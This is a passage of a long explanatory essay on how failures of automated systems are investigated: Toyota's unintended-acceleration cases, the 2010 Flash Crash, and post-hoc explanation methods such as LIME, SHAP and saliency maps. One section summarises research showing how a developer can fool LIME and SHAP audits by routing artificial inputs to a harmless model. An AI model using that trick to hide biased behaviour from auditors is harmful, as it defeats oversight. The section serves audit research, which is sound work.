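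NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011) puts such reports at about one a year for every 100,000 vehicles. NASA's engineers never found a Toyota that reproduced a large unintended throttle opening, so they searched the design for faults that could open the throttle wide without storing a trouble code, the car's record of a detected fault. They focused on faults that leave no code because inspections after these events had typically found no evidence of a failure.

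The engineers identified two possible causes of the acceleration. Two electrical faults in the pedal sensors might together imitate a real press of the pedal, or the main processor's software might open the throttle without the monitoring system detecting it. The engineers found one of the two electrical faults in a pedal from a car that was the subject of a complaint, where a tin whisker (a hair-like metal growth) had connected the two sensor signals. They found no sign that the second fault had occurred in any car, and warranty records did not show the pattern of trouble codes they expected from such faults.

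NASA's engineers studied more than 280,000 lines of code from the 2005 Camry. They used tools that search code for errors without running it, explored the possible states of the most suspect parts, and built working models of the throttle control. They also tested the effect of radio fields on six cars bought from owners who had complained. The fields were 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with a typical certification level of about 30. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up. In another test, the engineers fed an unrealistically strong signal directly into both pedal wires. The throttle opened, and the car stored no trouble code. NASA set this aside because nothing in ordinary use would produce such a signal. Still, the result means a missing code doesn't rule out an electronic cause.

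NASA reported that, with the tools it used, "software defects that unilaterally cause a UA [unintended acceleration] were not found". It cautioned that the lack of proof of an electronic cause "does not mean it could not occur", but it did not find the electronics to be a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had described.

Officials dropped the qualifications when they repeated the result. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), published with NASA's report on 8 February, states that NASA found no flaws in the code that would cause unintended acceleration, but does not mention the limits of the tools. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, went further, saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period" (quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration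 Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*).

The software appendix, NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, lists work that the team had not finished. The team's timing tool could not analyse several tasks running at once. The team did not start building a test version of the complete program until mid-July 2010, a month before the software study ended. It had not tested enough to determine how the car would behave if the processor restarted during driving. It also did not analyse some of the recursion, in which a function calls itself, directly or through other functions, and can use more memory than engineers have set aside.

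NHTSA had other explanations for the complaints. Toyota had already recalled more than seven million vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal could stick. But most complaints described a car surging from a standstill or a very low speed, often with brakes that seemed useless. NHTSA thought most of these drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. Event data recorders from crashed cars it inspected in 2010 showed drivers pressing the accelerator and braking late or not at all, except in one case of a trapped pedal. NHTSA considered a trapped pedal the most likely cause of the rarer, prolonged events at high speed.

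### How one changed bit could hold a throttle open

The 2007 Oklahoma crash did not belong neatly to either group. Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013) describes how Jean Bookout, 76, was leaving a freeway in a 2005 Camry when the car sped down the exit ramp and crashed. She was seriously injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

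Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software (the programs inside machines such as cars), worked for people suing Toyota. He wrote in a blog post, *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), that he had led a team of seven engineers reviewing the code since January 2012. At the Bookout trial, he blamed a program called "Task X", whose real name the court had hidden to protect Toyota's secrets.

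Task X ran many times a second. Among other jobs, it read the accelerator pedal and calculated how far the throttle should open. Another part of the software then moved the throttle to that angle. The operating system kept a list with one bit for each task, set to 1 if the task should run and 0 if it should not. If something changed Task X's bit to 0, the task would stop, which engineers call task death, and the software would keep using the last angle Task X had calculated. If the car was accelerating at that moment, the throttle would stay open whatever the driver did with the accelerator.

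Toyota's fail-safes were supposed to catch such a fault. A watchdog timer restarted the processor if the software stopped responding, but Barr testified that it would not detect that this one task had died. A second processor compared signals from the brake. If the driver pressed or released the brake after Task X had died, this check would reduce the throttle to idle about 0.2 seconds later and stall the engine about three seconds after that. But if the driver was already pressing the brake when the task died, even lightly, the check did nothing until the driver fully released it. The plaintiffs' tests on a Camry confirmed this gap.

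Barr proposed several ways the bit could change, including software bugs that overwrite memory. One was an overflow of the stack, the memory a program uses for temporary data, which could overwrite the data the operating system used to run its tasks. Toyota had set aside 4,096 bytes for the stack and calculated a maximum use of 1,688, or 41 percent, with a tool that could not count recursion. Barr's team put the maximum at 94 percent before counting recursion.

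The experts also criticised how Toyota had written the software, according to a summary of their testimony by Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy that has long faulted NHTSA's handling of these complaints. The code had more than 10,000 global variables, which any part of a program can read or change. Philip Koopman, the plaintiffs' other software expert, said the academic standard was zero and that five or ten might be acceptable in practice. Toyota's programmers had not reviewed one another's code, and the company had never checked the source code of the second processor, which came from its supplier Denso.

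These practices make hidden faults more likely and harder to find, but their presence doesn't establish which fault occurred on a particular day. A badly organised program can run for years without Task X stopping.

### From a possible mechanism to an actual one

Barr testified that the death of Task X, possibly along with other tasks, had more likely than not caused the crash, and that a loss of vacuum had then kept the brakes from stopping the car. For this explanation to be true, several things must have happened on the ramp:

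- something changed the bit for Task X;
- the throttle was open far enough at that moment to drive the car forward;
- Bookout was already touching the brake, and never fully released it afterwards;
- the brakes lost much of their power assistance.

The last two conditions are hard to meet together. Power brakes draw on a reserve of vacuum, and NASA found that drivers can use it up by pumping the pedal when the throttle is wide open. But fully releasing the pedal, even once, would have triggered the check that closes the throttle. Bookout would therefore have had to pump the brake without ever fully releasing it. A frightened driver might do that, but no record shows whether she did.

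Koopman (2014) cites 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the throttle was open while the car was braking. The marks are good evidence that Bookout was trying to stop, but according to accounts of the trial, she had pulled the parking brake, which acts on the rear wheels. A driver who did this while pressing the accelerator by mistake could have left the same marks.

The jury had to judge which explanation was more probable without knowing how often each cause occurs. Testers had stopped Task X deliberately, so nobody had measured how often it stops on its own in ordinary driving. NASA had concluded that the available data could not show how often pedal mistakes cause unintended acceleration. Barr's estimate that the software was more likely than not the cause therefore rested on expert judgement, as did Toyota's contrary view.

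Inspecting the electronics after the crash could not have settled the matter. The car's event data recorder stored nothing from before a crash, and NASA noted that there was no way to capture what the software had been doing. Restarting the car would also have reset the task list to normal. A short log of pedal positions, throttle angle and running tasks would probably have decided the case.

However, the experts could have checked one important point on which they disagreed. NASA reported that the software protected its throttle variables by storing several copies, and that the memory could detect and correct errors. Barr testified that neither protection covered the throttle angle or the task list. Inspecting the chip and the relevant code could show who was right, but not what caused Bookout's crash. If Barr was right, NASA had judged the software safer than it was.

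Longer access to the code can also reveal new faults. Federal court minutes in *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc* (2013) record that Barr's long report of April 2013 described the death of a task, and that a later supplement added another bug that he thought could open the throttle without any action by the driver. If the bug was real, Barr had missed it during more than a year of work on the code, so NASA's four months were probably not enough to find every fault.

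### The verdict, and the Guardian's version of it

*Toyota's killer firmware* (Dunn, 2013) reports that the jury found against Toyota on 24 October 2013. The jury awarded $1.5 million for each of the two women and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", according to a blog post by Barr copied in *Text of @embeddedbarr Michael Barr's censored blog post after Bookout trial win* (Benjaminson, 2014). The parties settled for an undisclosed sum before the jury could set punitive damages, so no higher court reviewed the evidence. Toyota said it strongly disagreed with the verdict.

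Smith's essay in The Guardian tells this story without naming the case, and gets several details wrong:

| The essay's account | What the documents show |
|---|---|
| The driver died | The driver survived and her passenger died |
| NASA examined the code for six months | The software study took about four months, within a wider study of about ten |
| The software had millions of lines | NASA counted more than 280,000 |
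| Two experts dug into the code for 20 months | Barr led seven engineers, starting about 21 months before the verdict |
| The experts proved the family's case | Barr testified that the software was more likely than not the cause |

Only the last error changes the meaning of the story. NASA was studying whether the electronics could explain a large body of complaints, while the jury had to decide about one crash. Both could have been right if software caused Bookout's crash and pedal mistakes or floor mats caused nearly all the others. Smith instead describes NASA as having missed a cause that more patient experts then proved.

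### Two readings of one crash recorder

Later Toyotas recorded data for a few seconds before a crash, but people could still disagree about what the data meant. In June 2014 a woman was parking a 2010 Corolla when it hit a parked car. The recorder showed the accelerator at idle, the brake on, and the engine speed doubling in less than two seconds. Her husband, Robert Ruginis, took this as proof that the car had surged while she was braking, and petitioned NHTSA to investigate.

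NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015) interprets the recorder data differently. The recorder updated brake status instantly, but it updated vehicle speed, engine speed and accelerator pedal position only about every half second, and at different times. It showed the brake as "on" only at the moment of impact. NHTSA's testers confirmed that a quick press of the accelerator could fall between two readings and still produce the recorded rise in speed.

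NHTSA's explanation seems more likely, because the car's brakes worked when the agency tested them and the car gained 3.8 mph in the last 1.8 seconds. But that explanation assumes a pedal press that the recorder did not capture. More frequent readings, timed by a common clock, would have settled the disagreement.

NHTSA denied the petition in May 2015. Safety Research & Strategies' *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition* reports that Barr says he tried to tell the agency about his findings and nobody replied. In August, NHTSA rejected another petition, reasoning that the earlier studies had already covered low-speed surges in Toyotas with electronic throttles (NHTSA, 2015).

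Outsiders could not easily check either side. NASA's engineers worked in offices that Toyota controlled, on computers it provided, and NHTSA blacked out parts of the published report. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that independent experts could hardly tell how the agencies had reached their conclusions. Barr's team also worked under strict security, so other engineers could not repeat its analysis.

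Almost everyone involved also had something to lose. Toyota faced hundreds of lawsuits, plaintiffs' lawyers had hired Barr, and a software defect would have called into question investigations that NHTSA had already closed. In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation, and admitted misleading the public about floor mats and sticking pedals. The admission damaged Toyota's credibility, but the agreement did not concern the throttle software.

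In 2012, before the Bookout trial, the National Academy of Sciences reviewed NHTSA's work and found the agency justified in closing its investigations. No public study since the trial has tested Barr's findings on the full code. After the verdict, Toyota settled more than 250 injury and death cases, by Safety Research & Strategies' count, which left fewer chances to argue the question in court. The cause of Bookout's crash is unproven and, without a record from the car, will probably remain so.

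### A sell order that ignored the price

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 left far more data. Share prices had been falling all day on worries about Greek debt. At about 2:41 p.m. they began to plunge, and within minutes the Dow Jones index was nearly 1,000 points below the previous day's close. It recovered most of the sudden loss within about 20 minutes. Smith wrote that this happened for no apparent reason, but the US regulators of share trading (the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC) and futures (the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, or CFTC) had already published a detailed explanation on 30 September 2010.

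Their joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, begins with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades in Chicago. A mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against further falls. Its program aimed to keep its sales at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

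| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 E-minis they had just bought; the price falls 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The same traders account for about half of all trading; the price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's safety system stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price begins to recover |
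| Just after 2:50 | The fund's program finishes |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They bought some of the fund's contracts, then sold them on, often to one another, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. This raised trading volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts, and the fund's program sold more when volume rose. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, the program would sell 900 in the next. If traders passing contracts around raised the volume to 40,000, it would sell 3,600, even though there might be no more real buyers than before.

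The shortage of buyers then spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading programs paused automatically because prices had moved so sharply, and some firms withdrew from the market while people checked what was happening. Some orders were filled at stub quotes, which are placeholder prices set so far from the market price that traders never expect anyone to accept them. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 percent away from their earlier levels, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

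CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, objected that the fund's order made up less than 9 percent of trading while it was active, and that more than half of it was sold while prices were rising. The regulators' figures support this. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 during the recovery, at more than twice the earlier pace. A large order sold this way therefore does not always push prices down, and its effect depends on who is willing to buy.

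But total volume is a poor guide to the order's importance, because so much of it was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts more than they bought, while investors building theirs bought only about 50,000. Without the fund's 35,000, the sellers would have sold about 45,000, which the buyers could have absorbed. Other traders would have acted differently without the order, so this calculation is not conclusive, but it is good reason not to dismiss the order's role.

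### Fast traders, separate markets and fake orders

Andrei Kirilenko, who worked at the CFTC, and his colleagues Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun examined E-mini trades account by account. In *The Flash Crash* (Journal of Finance, 2017), they compared how 16 high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May and on the three days before. When prices collapsed, the firms traded as they usually did, keeping their holdings small and selling when they had bought too much. An earlier version of the paper concluded that these firms had not triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile.

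This finding fits the regulators' sequence of events but changes what it implies. If the high-frequency firms had abandoned their usual role, regulators might look for a way to make them stay. But if the firms' ordinary rules made the fall worse, the weakness existed before 6 May, and enough selling could expose it. The study covers only futures, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that some firms stopped trading individual shares.

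In another paper, *The Flash Crash* (2019), finance researchers Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen examined the connection between markets. Investors can trade the same index through the E-mini in Chicago or through SPY, a fund whose shares trade on stock exchanges. If the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, other traders normally buy the E-mini and sell SPY, which spreads the selling over both markets. Menkveld and Yueshen found that this trading broke down shortly before the steepest fall, which cut E-mini sellers off from buyers in the other market.

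The regulators had described traders carrying the selling pressure from futures into shares. Their account is compatible with Menkveld and Yueshen's for the early minutes, when the connection between the two markets still worked. The accounts differ about the worst moments, where the order of events matters because falling prices may themselves have frightened traders away from both markets. Menkveld and Yueshen's timing suggests that the connection broke down before prices fell fastest, though they were already falling.

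In April 2015 US authorities unsealed charges against Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program kept several large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price came close. According to the CFTC, these orders put nearly $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini for more than two hours on 6 May 2010. The regulators' 2010 report had not mentioned spoofing.

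The CFTC said that Sarao was significantly responsible for an imbalance of orders that was one of the conditions behind the crash. This is compatible with the other accounts, since his fake sell orders might have discouraged buyers before the fund began to sell. But Sarao's program had stopped by 2:40, about a minute before the plunge. He also used similar methods on many other days without a crash, so spoofing alone was not enough to cause one, though the same could be said of large sell orders.

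Most of these explanations concern different steps in the same sequence of events. Nervous investors, and perhaps Sarao, weakened the market. The fund's program added heavy selling, high-frequency traders passed the contracts around, and the connection with the share market failed. Experts disagree mainly about how much each step mattered and whether the crash would have happened without it.

### What later research could and could not settle

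To answer that question, researchers would have to rerun the afternoon without the fund's orders. They can't simply delete those orders from the record and replay the rest, because every other program would have reacted to different prices. They would need the private code of hundreds of firms and a model of the people who switched programs off.

The trading records were also better for futures than for stocks. The CFTC could identify the account behind each E-mini futures trade, but the SEC had no single record of orders across all the stock exchanges and had to assemble one from many sources. Nanex, a market data company, found that some New York Stock Exchange prices had reached the public feed late, with timestamps that concealed the delay. Nanex considered the delay an important cause of the crash, but the regulators did not consider it a primary one.

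Outside researchers also could not freely use the confidential account-level data, and the CFTC suspended its programme for visiting academics after CME Group complained about papers that used the data. Some of the parties had interests at stake as well. CME earned fees from the trading under examination, the high-frequency firms feared new rules, and prosecutors were trying to prove a case against Sarao.

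Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin came closest to comparing the rival triggers in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, first released in 2016. They examined every order in the E-mini market to the millisecond, including orders that never led to a trade. They concluded that Sarao's spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the data were consistent with the regulators' explanation, which combined poor market conditions with a large sell order. They also built a simulation in which such an order produced a crash. Like the tests in which engineers stopped Task X, the simulation shows what could happen. The sell-order explanation has better support than Barr's account of the Bookout crash, because records show that the fund placed the order, when it ran and how much it sold.

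Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, so no trial examined his part in the crash. Researchers now broadly accept that the fund's order contributed to the crash, but they have not agreed on whether it would have caused a crash on a calmer day, or whether the market would have crashed on 6 May without it.

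## What do post-hoc explanations of a model's decision show?

Investigators in Tempe left open why Uber's classifier kept changing its label for a woman pushing a bicycle. Unlike the disputes over Toyota and the Flash Crash, this question concerns a learned model. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining a single output of such a model afterward. Most are feature attributions, which give each input a score for its contribution to that output.

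An attribution for the Tempe classifier might give high scores to the sensor readings from the bicycle's frame and low scores to those from the woman's legs. This would help an engineer if the attribution were faithful, meaning it matched the process that produced the label, but an unfaithful attribution can look just as plausible.

### A simple model near one decision

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which treats the model as a black box and learns about it by altering its input. To explain why a classifier labelled a photograph "wolf", LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model in which each patch raises or lowers the wolf score by a fixed amount, giving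 more weight to copies that resemble the original. The patches with the largest amounts form the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation of an input x is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here f is the black box and L measures how badly g imitates it. For the linear version, L is the sum of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² over the altered copies, where z is a copy and z′ is the list of patches it keeps. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks as the copy becomes less like x. Ω(g) penalises complexity, for example by ruling out any explanation with more than ten patches.

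The analyst has to choose the size of the patches, the number of copies and how quickly the weights shrink, and each choice can alter the explanation. Because LIME picks the copies at random, two runs can also differ. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two further limits. If a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures "retro" because of their overall colour, no set of patches can explain the label. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to x, no linear model will approximate it well, though LIME can measure how poor the fit is.

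### Dividing an output among its inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Their method, SHAP, in effect adds the inputs one at a time and records how much the output changes as each one joins. The change can depend on which inputs joined earlier, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible order. For a model with n inputs, the value of input i is

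φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and v(S) is the model's output when only those inputs are available.

Most models can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP uses the model's average output over plausible values of the missing inputs. The number of possible sets of inputs doubles with each extra input, so programs usually estimate SHAP values from a sample of those sets. They also often assume that inputs vary independently, so they may run a loan model on a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job.

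Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. A missing input must score zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs, that input's score must not fall. These are sensible rules for dividing a total, but they don't guarantee that a score predicts what will happen when someone changes the input.

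Suppose a bank's software blocks a large payment that a customer sends abroad. The software could be using an AND rule, which blocks payments that are both large and foreign, or an OR rule, which blocks payments that are either. The two inputs, "large" and "foreign", are both 1 for this payment and 0 in the baseline. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input switches from 0 to 1, taken over every order of switching the inputs. Only the second switch changes the output from 0 to 1 under the AND rule, and only the first does under the OR rule. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is ½ under both rules.

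| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither input | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one input | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each input | ½ | ½ |
| Smallest change that unblocks the payment | Either input | Both inputs |

If a customer sends a smaller amount abroad, the transfer goes through under AND but not under OR. The two sensor designs discussed earlier have the same structure. In both, a car failed to brake after mud covered its lidar and glare blinded its camera. An engineer who saw only the Shapley values would not know whether repairing one sensor was enough to make the car brake.

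LIME can distinguish AND from OR, depending on its settings. Suppose it tests all four combinations of inputs and divides a combination's weight by four for each input that differs from the original. The linear fit then gives each input a score of 0.8 under AND and 0.2 under OR, because the cases in which only one input changes carry much more weight than the case in which both change. If all four combinations have equal weight, every score is 0.5 under both rules.

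### Slopes and smallest changes

A program with access to a neural network's weights can directly calculate, for each pixel x, how much the score S for a label would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This is the gradient, ∂S/∂x. A saliency map is a picture in which the pixels with the steepest gradients appear brightest.

A gradient is exact only for tiny changes. If the network is almost certain of its label, a small change to an important pixel may hardly affect the score. Integrated Gradients, a popular alternative, starts from a baseline such as a black image and moves in small steps to the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. To clean up the map, SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image, while Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the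 network. GradCAM uses the gradient at a late layer instead of at the pixels.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced another output, such as "with $5,000 more income, you would have received the loan". For the blocked payment, it would name one change under AND and two under OR, a difference that the Shapley values don't show.

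Many different changes to an input would usually alter the model's decision, and some are useless as explanations. A rejected loan applicant can't act on learning that the model would have approved someone ten years younger. In a photograph, the smallest change that alters the label may be a set of pixel changes too faint for a person to see, which would reveal nothing about how the model handles bicycles. A counterfactual explanation is also narrower than the counterfactual test in an accident inquiry, because it changes only the model's input, not the world. An applicant who really earned more might also have a different job, and the model might respond to that too.

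### Maps from scrambled networks

A simple program that finds edges in pictures can produce a convincing outline of a bird, as a saliency map can, without using the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A scrambled network can no longer recognise birds, so a map that describes the network should change.

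The gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from a combination of it with GradCAM, stayed the same however much of the network was scrambled. In the Integrated Gradients maps, the bird remained visible, but the positive and negative scores changed position, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image can remain visible in the map whatever the network does.

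In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the wrong labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about what a handwritten zero looks like. Integrated Gradients still produced a map that clearly showed the digit's shape, and the researchers warned that an analyst could mistake it for a genuine explanation.

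A method that fails these tests can't help anyone find a fault in a network, because it would draw much the same map for one without the fault. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that it describes their effect correctly. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depends on how the tester randomises the weights. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites Yona and Greenfeld (2021) as showing that it also depends on the data, so the tests alone are not enough to rank methods.

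Researchers have since applied such tests to other models, and some newer models pass. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to object detectors, which find and label several things in one scene. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), researchers scrambled HiT, an image classifier they had designed so that people could trace its output to patches of the image, and its maps changed greatly. HiT thus avoids the failure that Adebayo and colleagues found in Guided Backpropagation, but its success doesn't help with maps of the networks that companies already use.

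### Hidden rules and conflicting explanations

LIME and SHAP run a model on artificial inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit this, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). The developer adds a program that recognises artificial inputs and sends them to a harmless model, while real applicants go to a biased one. The explanation then mostly describes the harmless model. An auditor who could only query the system from outside might be fooled, but one with the source code would have a good chance of finding the extra program.

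Even without deception, explanations of the same decision often conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often run into disagreements. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorts news by topic, they took the 11 words each method ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of these words appeared in the same position on both lists. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

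Some of the apparent agreement between explanations means little. For a model that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, Krishna and colleagues compared the five inputs that each explanation ranked highest. The model has only seven inputs, so any two lists of five must share at least three.

The researchers also showed pairs of explanations to people who worked with machine learning and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to settle the conflict.

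Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the payment example, SHAP's 0.5 and LIME's 0.8 are both correct, but they measure different things. A user needs to know what each method measures to choose sensibly between them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree more often. But two methods can agree on an unfaithful explanation, and retraining produces a different model, so it can't explain why the old one failed.

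### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Suppose a loan model uses only income. It gives a score of 0.2 at the baseline income of zero and 0.6 at an applicant's income of $40,000. SHAP divides the difference between the two scores among the model's inputs, so income gets all of it, +0.4. This is true whether the model's score is still rising at $40,000 or peaked at $35,000 and is now falling, so the applicant can't tell from the +0.4 whether a slightly higher income would help.

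*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a general version of this. Its main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone.

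Imagine a test that uses only the attribution to decide whether a model's output is rising or falling near a particular input. Its specificity is the chance that it recognises a rising model, and its sensitivity is the chance that it recognises a falling one, each measured on the model where the test does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Guessing by coin toss, without using the attribution, gives 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit. The same holds for deciding whether the output responds to an input at all.

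The theorem requires two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the family of possible models must be flexible enough to behave one way near the input and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second condition, but linear models don't. The guarantee also concerns the worst case, and the networks people actually train might be better behaved.

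Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at average cases too. They considered a family of simple curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a bell curve. For a range of baselines, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 was the opposite of the true slope's more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on both tasks. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate input, and a single pixel rarely means anything to a person.

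Scoring groups of inputs may explain a decision better than scoring each input separately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores can fail even for very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, and that group scores can avoid this problem. In the Tempe crash, one score for the woman and the bicycle together might have been more informative than a separate score for each sensor reading.

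Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. Someone can answer the loan applicant's question without attribution by raising the income in small steps and watching how the score changes.

Changing an input to see whether the output changes works well for a number such as income. Deleting a word or greying out part of a picture is riskier, because the result may be unlike anything in the model's training, and that alone may change the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one solution. Their company, Guide Labs, which designs its language models so that people can follow the calculations, trained one on text with some of the words hidden, so missing words are already familiar to it. This doesn't help with a model that somebody else has already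 trained without hidden words.

### Explaining a stack of models

These methods usually explain a single model, but many systems combine several. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) used a public set of 32,581 loan applications to build a stacked system that predicts whether borrowers will default. Five models each estimate the probability of default, and a small neural network combines their estimates. At the chosen cut-off, the stack caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults in the test data than a random forest, a simpler single model.

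None of the five models makes the decision on its own, so Pratama and Tseng explained the pipeline as a whole. They treated it as one function from the applicant's 17 inputs to the final probability, and applied SHAP to 100 applicants and LIME to 50.

This is a sound way to explain a stack, but the explanation still starts at the stack's inputs. Although a previous default was among the strongest predictors in a simple linear model, it ranked only 16th of the 17 inputs, probably because another input, the lender's own loan grade, already reflected the applicant's credit history. A refused applicant might therefore get an explanation that omits the earlier default, even though the default had lowered the grade and so affected the outcome.

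SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but two random lists of ten from 17 inputs would share about six on average. Only one input was in the top three of both, and LIME's most important input was 11th in SHAP's ranking. The two rankings of the eight shared inputs had a correlation of 0.43, which could be chance with so few inputs. The system nevertheless averaged the two methods' scores.

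Pratama and Tseng also report that the signs of some scores were unstable. Income raised the predicted risk for some applicants and lowered it for others, and the more common direction applied to only 53 percent of applicants, a split they call close to a coin flip. But a model in which higher income always lowers the risk could produce the same figure. In a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee's formula for the SHAP score multiplies the input's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the weight on income is negative, applicants with above-average incomes get negative scores and those with below-average incomes get positive ones.

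Their other stability results are more worrying. The scores varied widely within each of five groups of similar applicants. Random changes to the inputs at a strength of 1 percent also moved the predicted probability by 7.8 percentage points on average. Some of the variation in the explanations may therefore be faithful to the model, which itself treated nearly identical applicants differently.

In the last step, Phi-2, a small language model from 2023, turned the scores into prose. It received the four highest combined scores with their signs, the applicant's details and some general information about the model. Pratama and Tseng checked the result for one applicant, a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The stack estimated a 94 percent probability of default.

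| Factor | Combined score | Phi-2's account |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.33 | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | +0.12 | Raises risk |
| Venture as purpose | −0.07 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.06 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.01 | Raises risk |

Phi-2 gave the wrong direction for three of the four factors it named and left out by far the largest one. The prompt gave it scores for four factors, and age was not one of them. Its explanation was fluent and would probably have satisfied a loan officer who didn't have the scores.

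Pratama and Tseng recommend three automatic checks before anyone sees such a text. Every factor it names should have been in the prompt, the direction it gives for each factor should match the sign of that factor's score, and it should mention the largest factor. These checks are easy to run and would have stopped this explanation. The study examined only one text, so it gives no estimate of how often such errors happen, and a more capable language model might make fewer of them.

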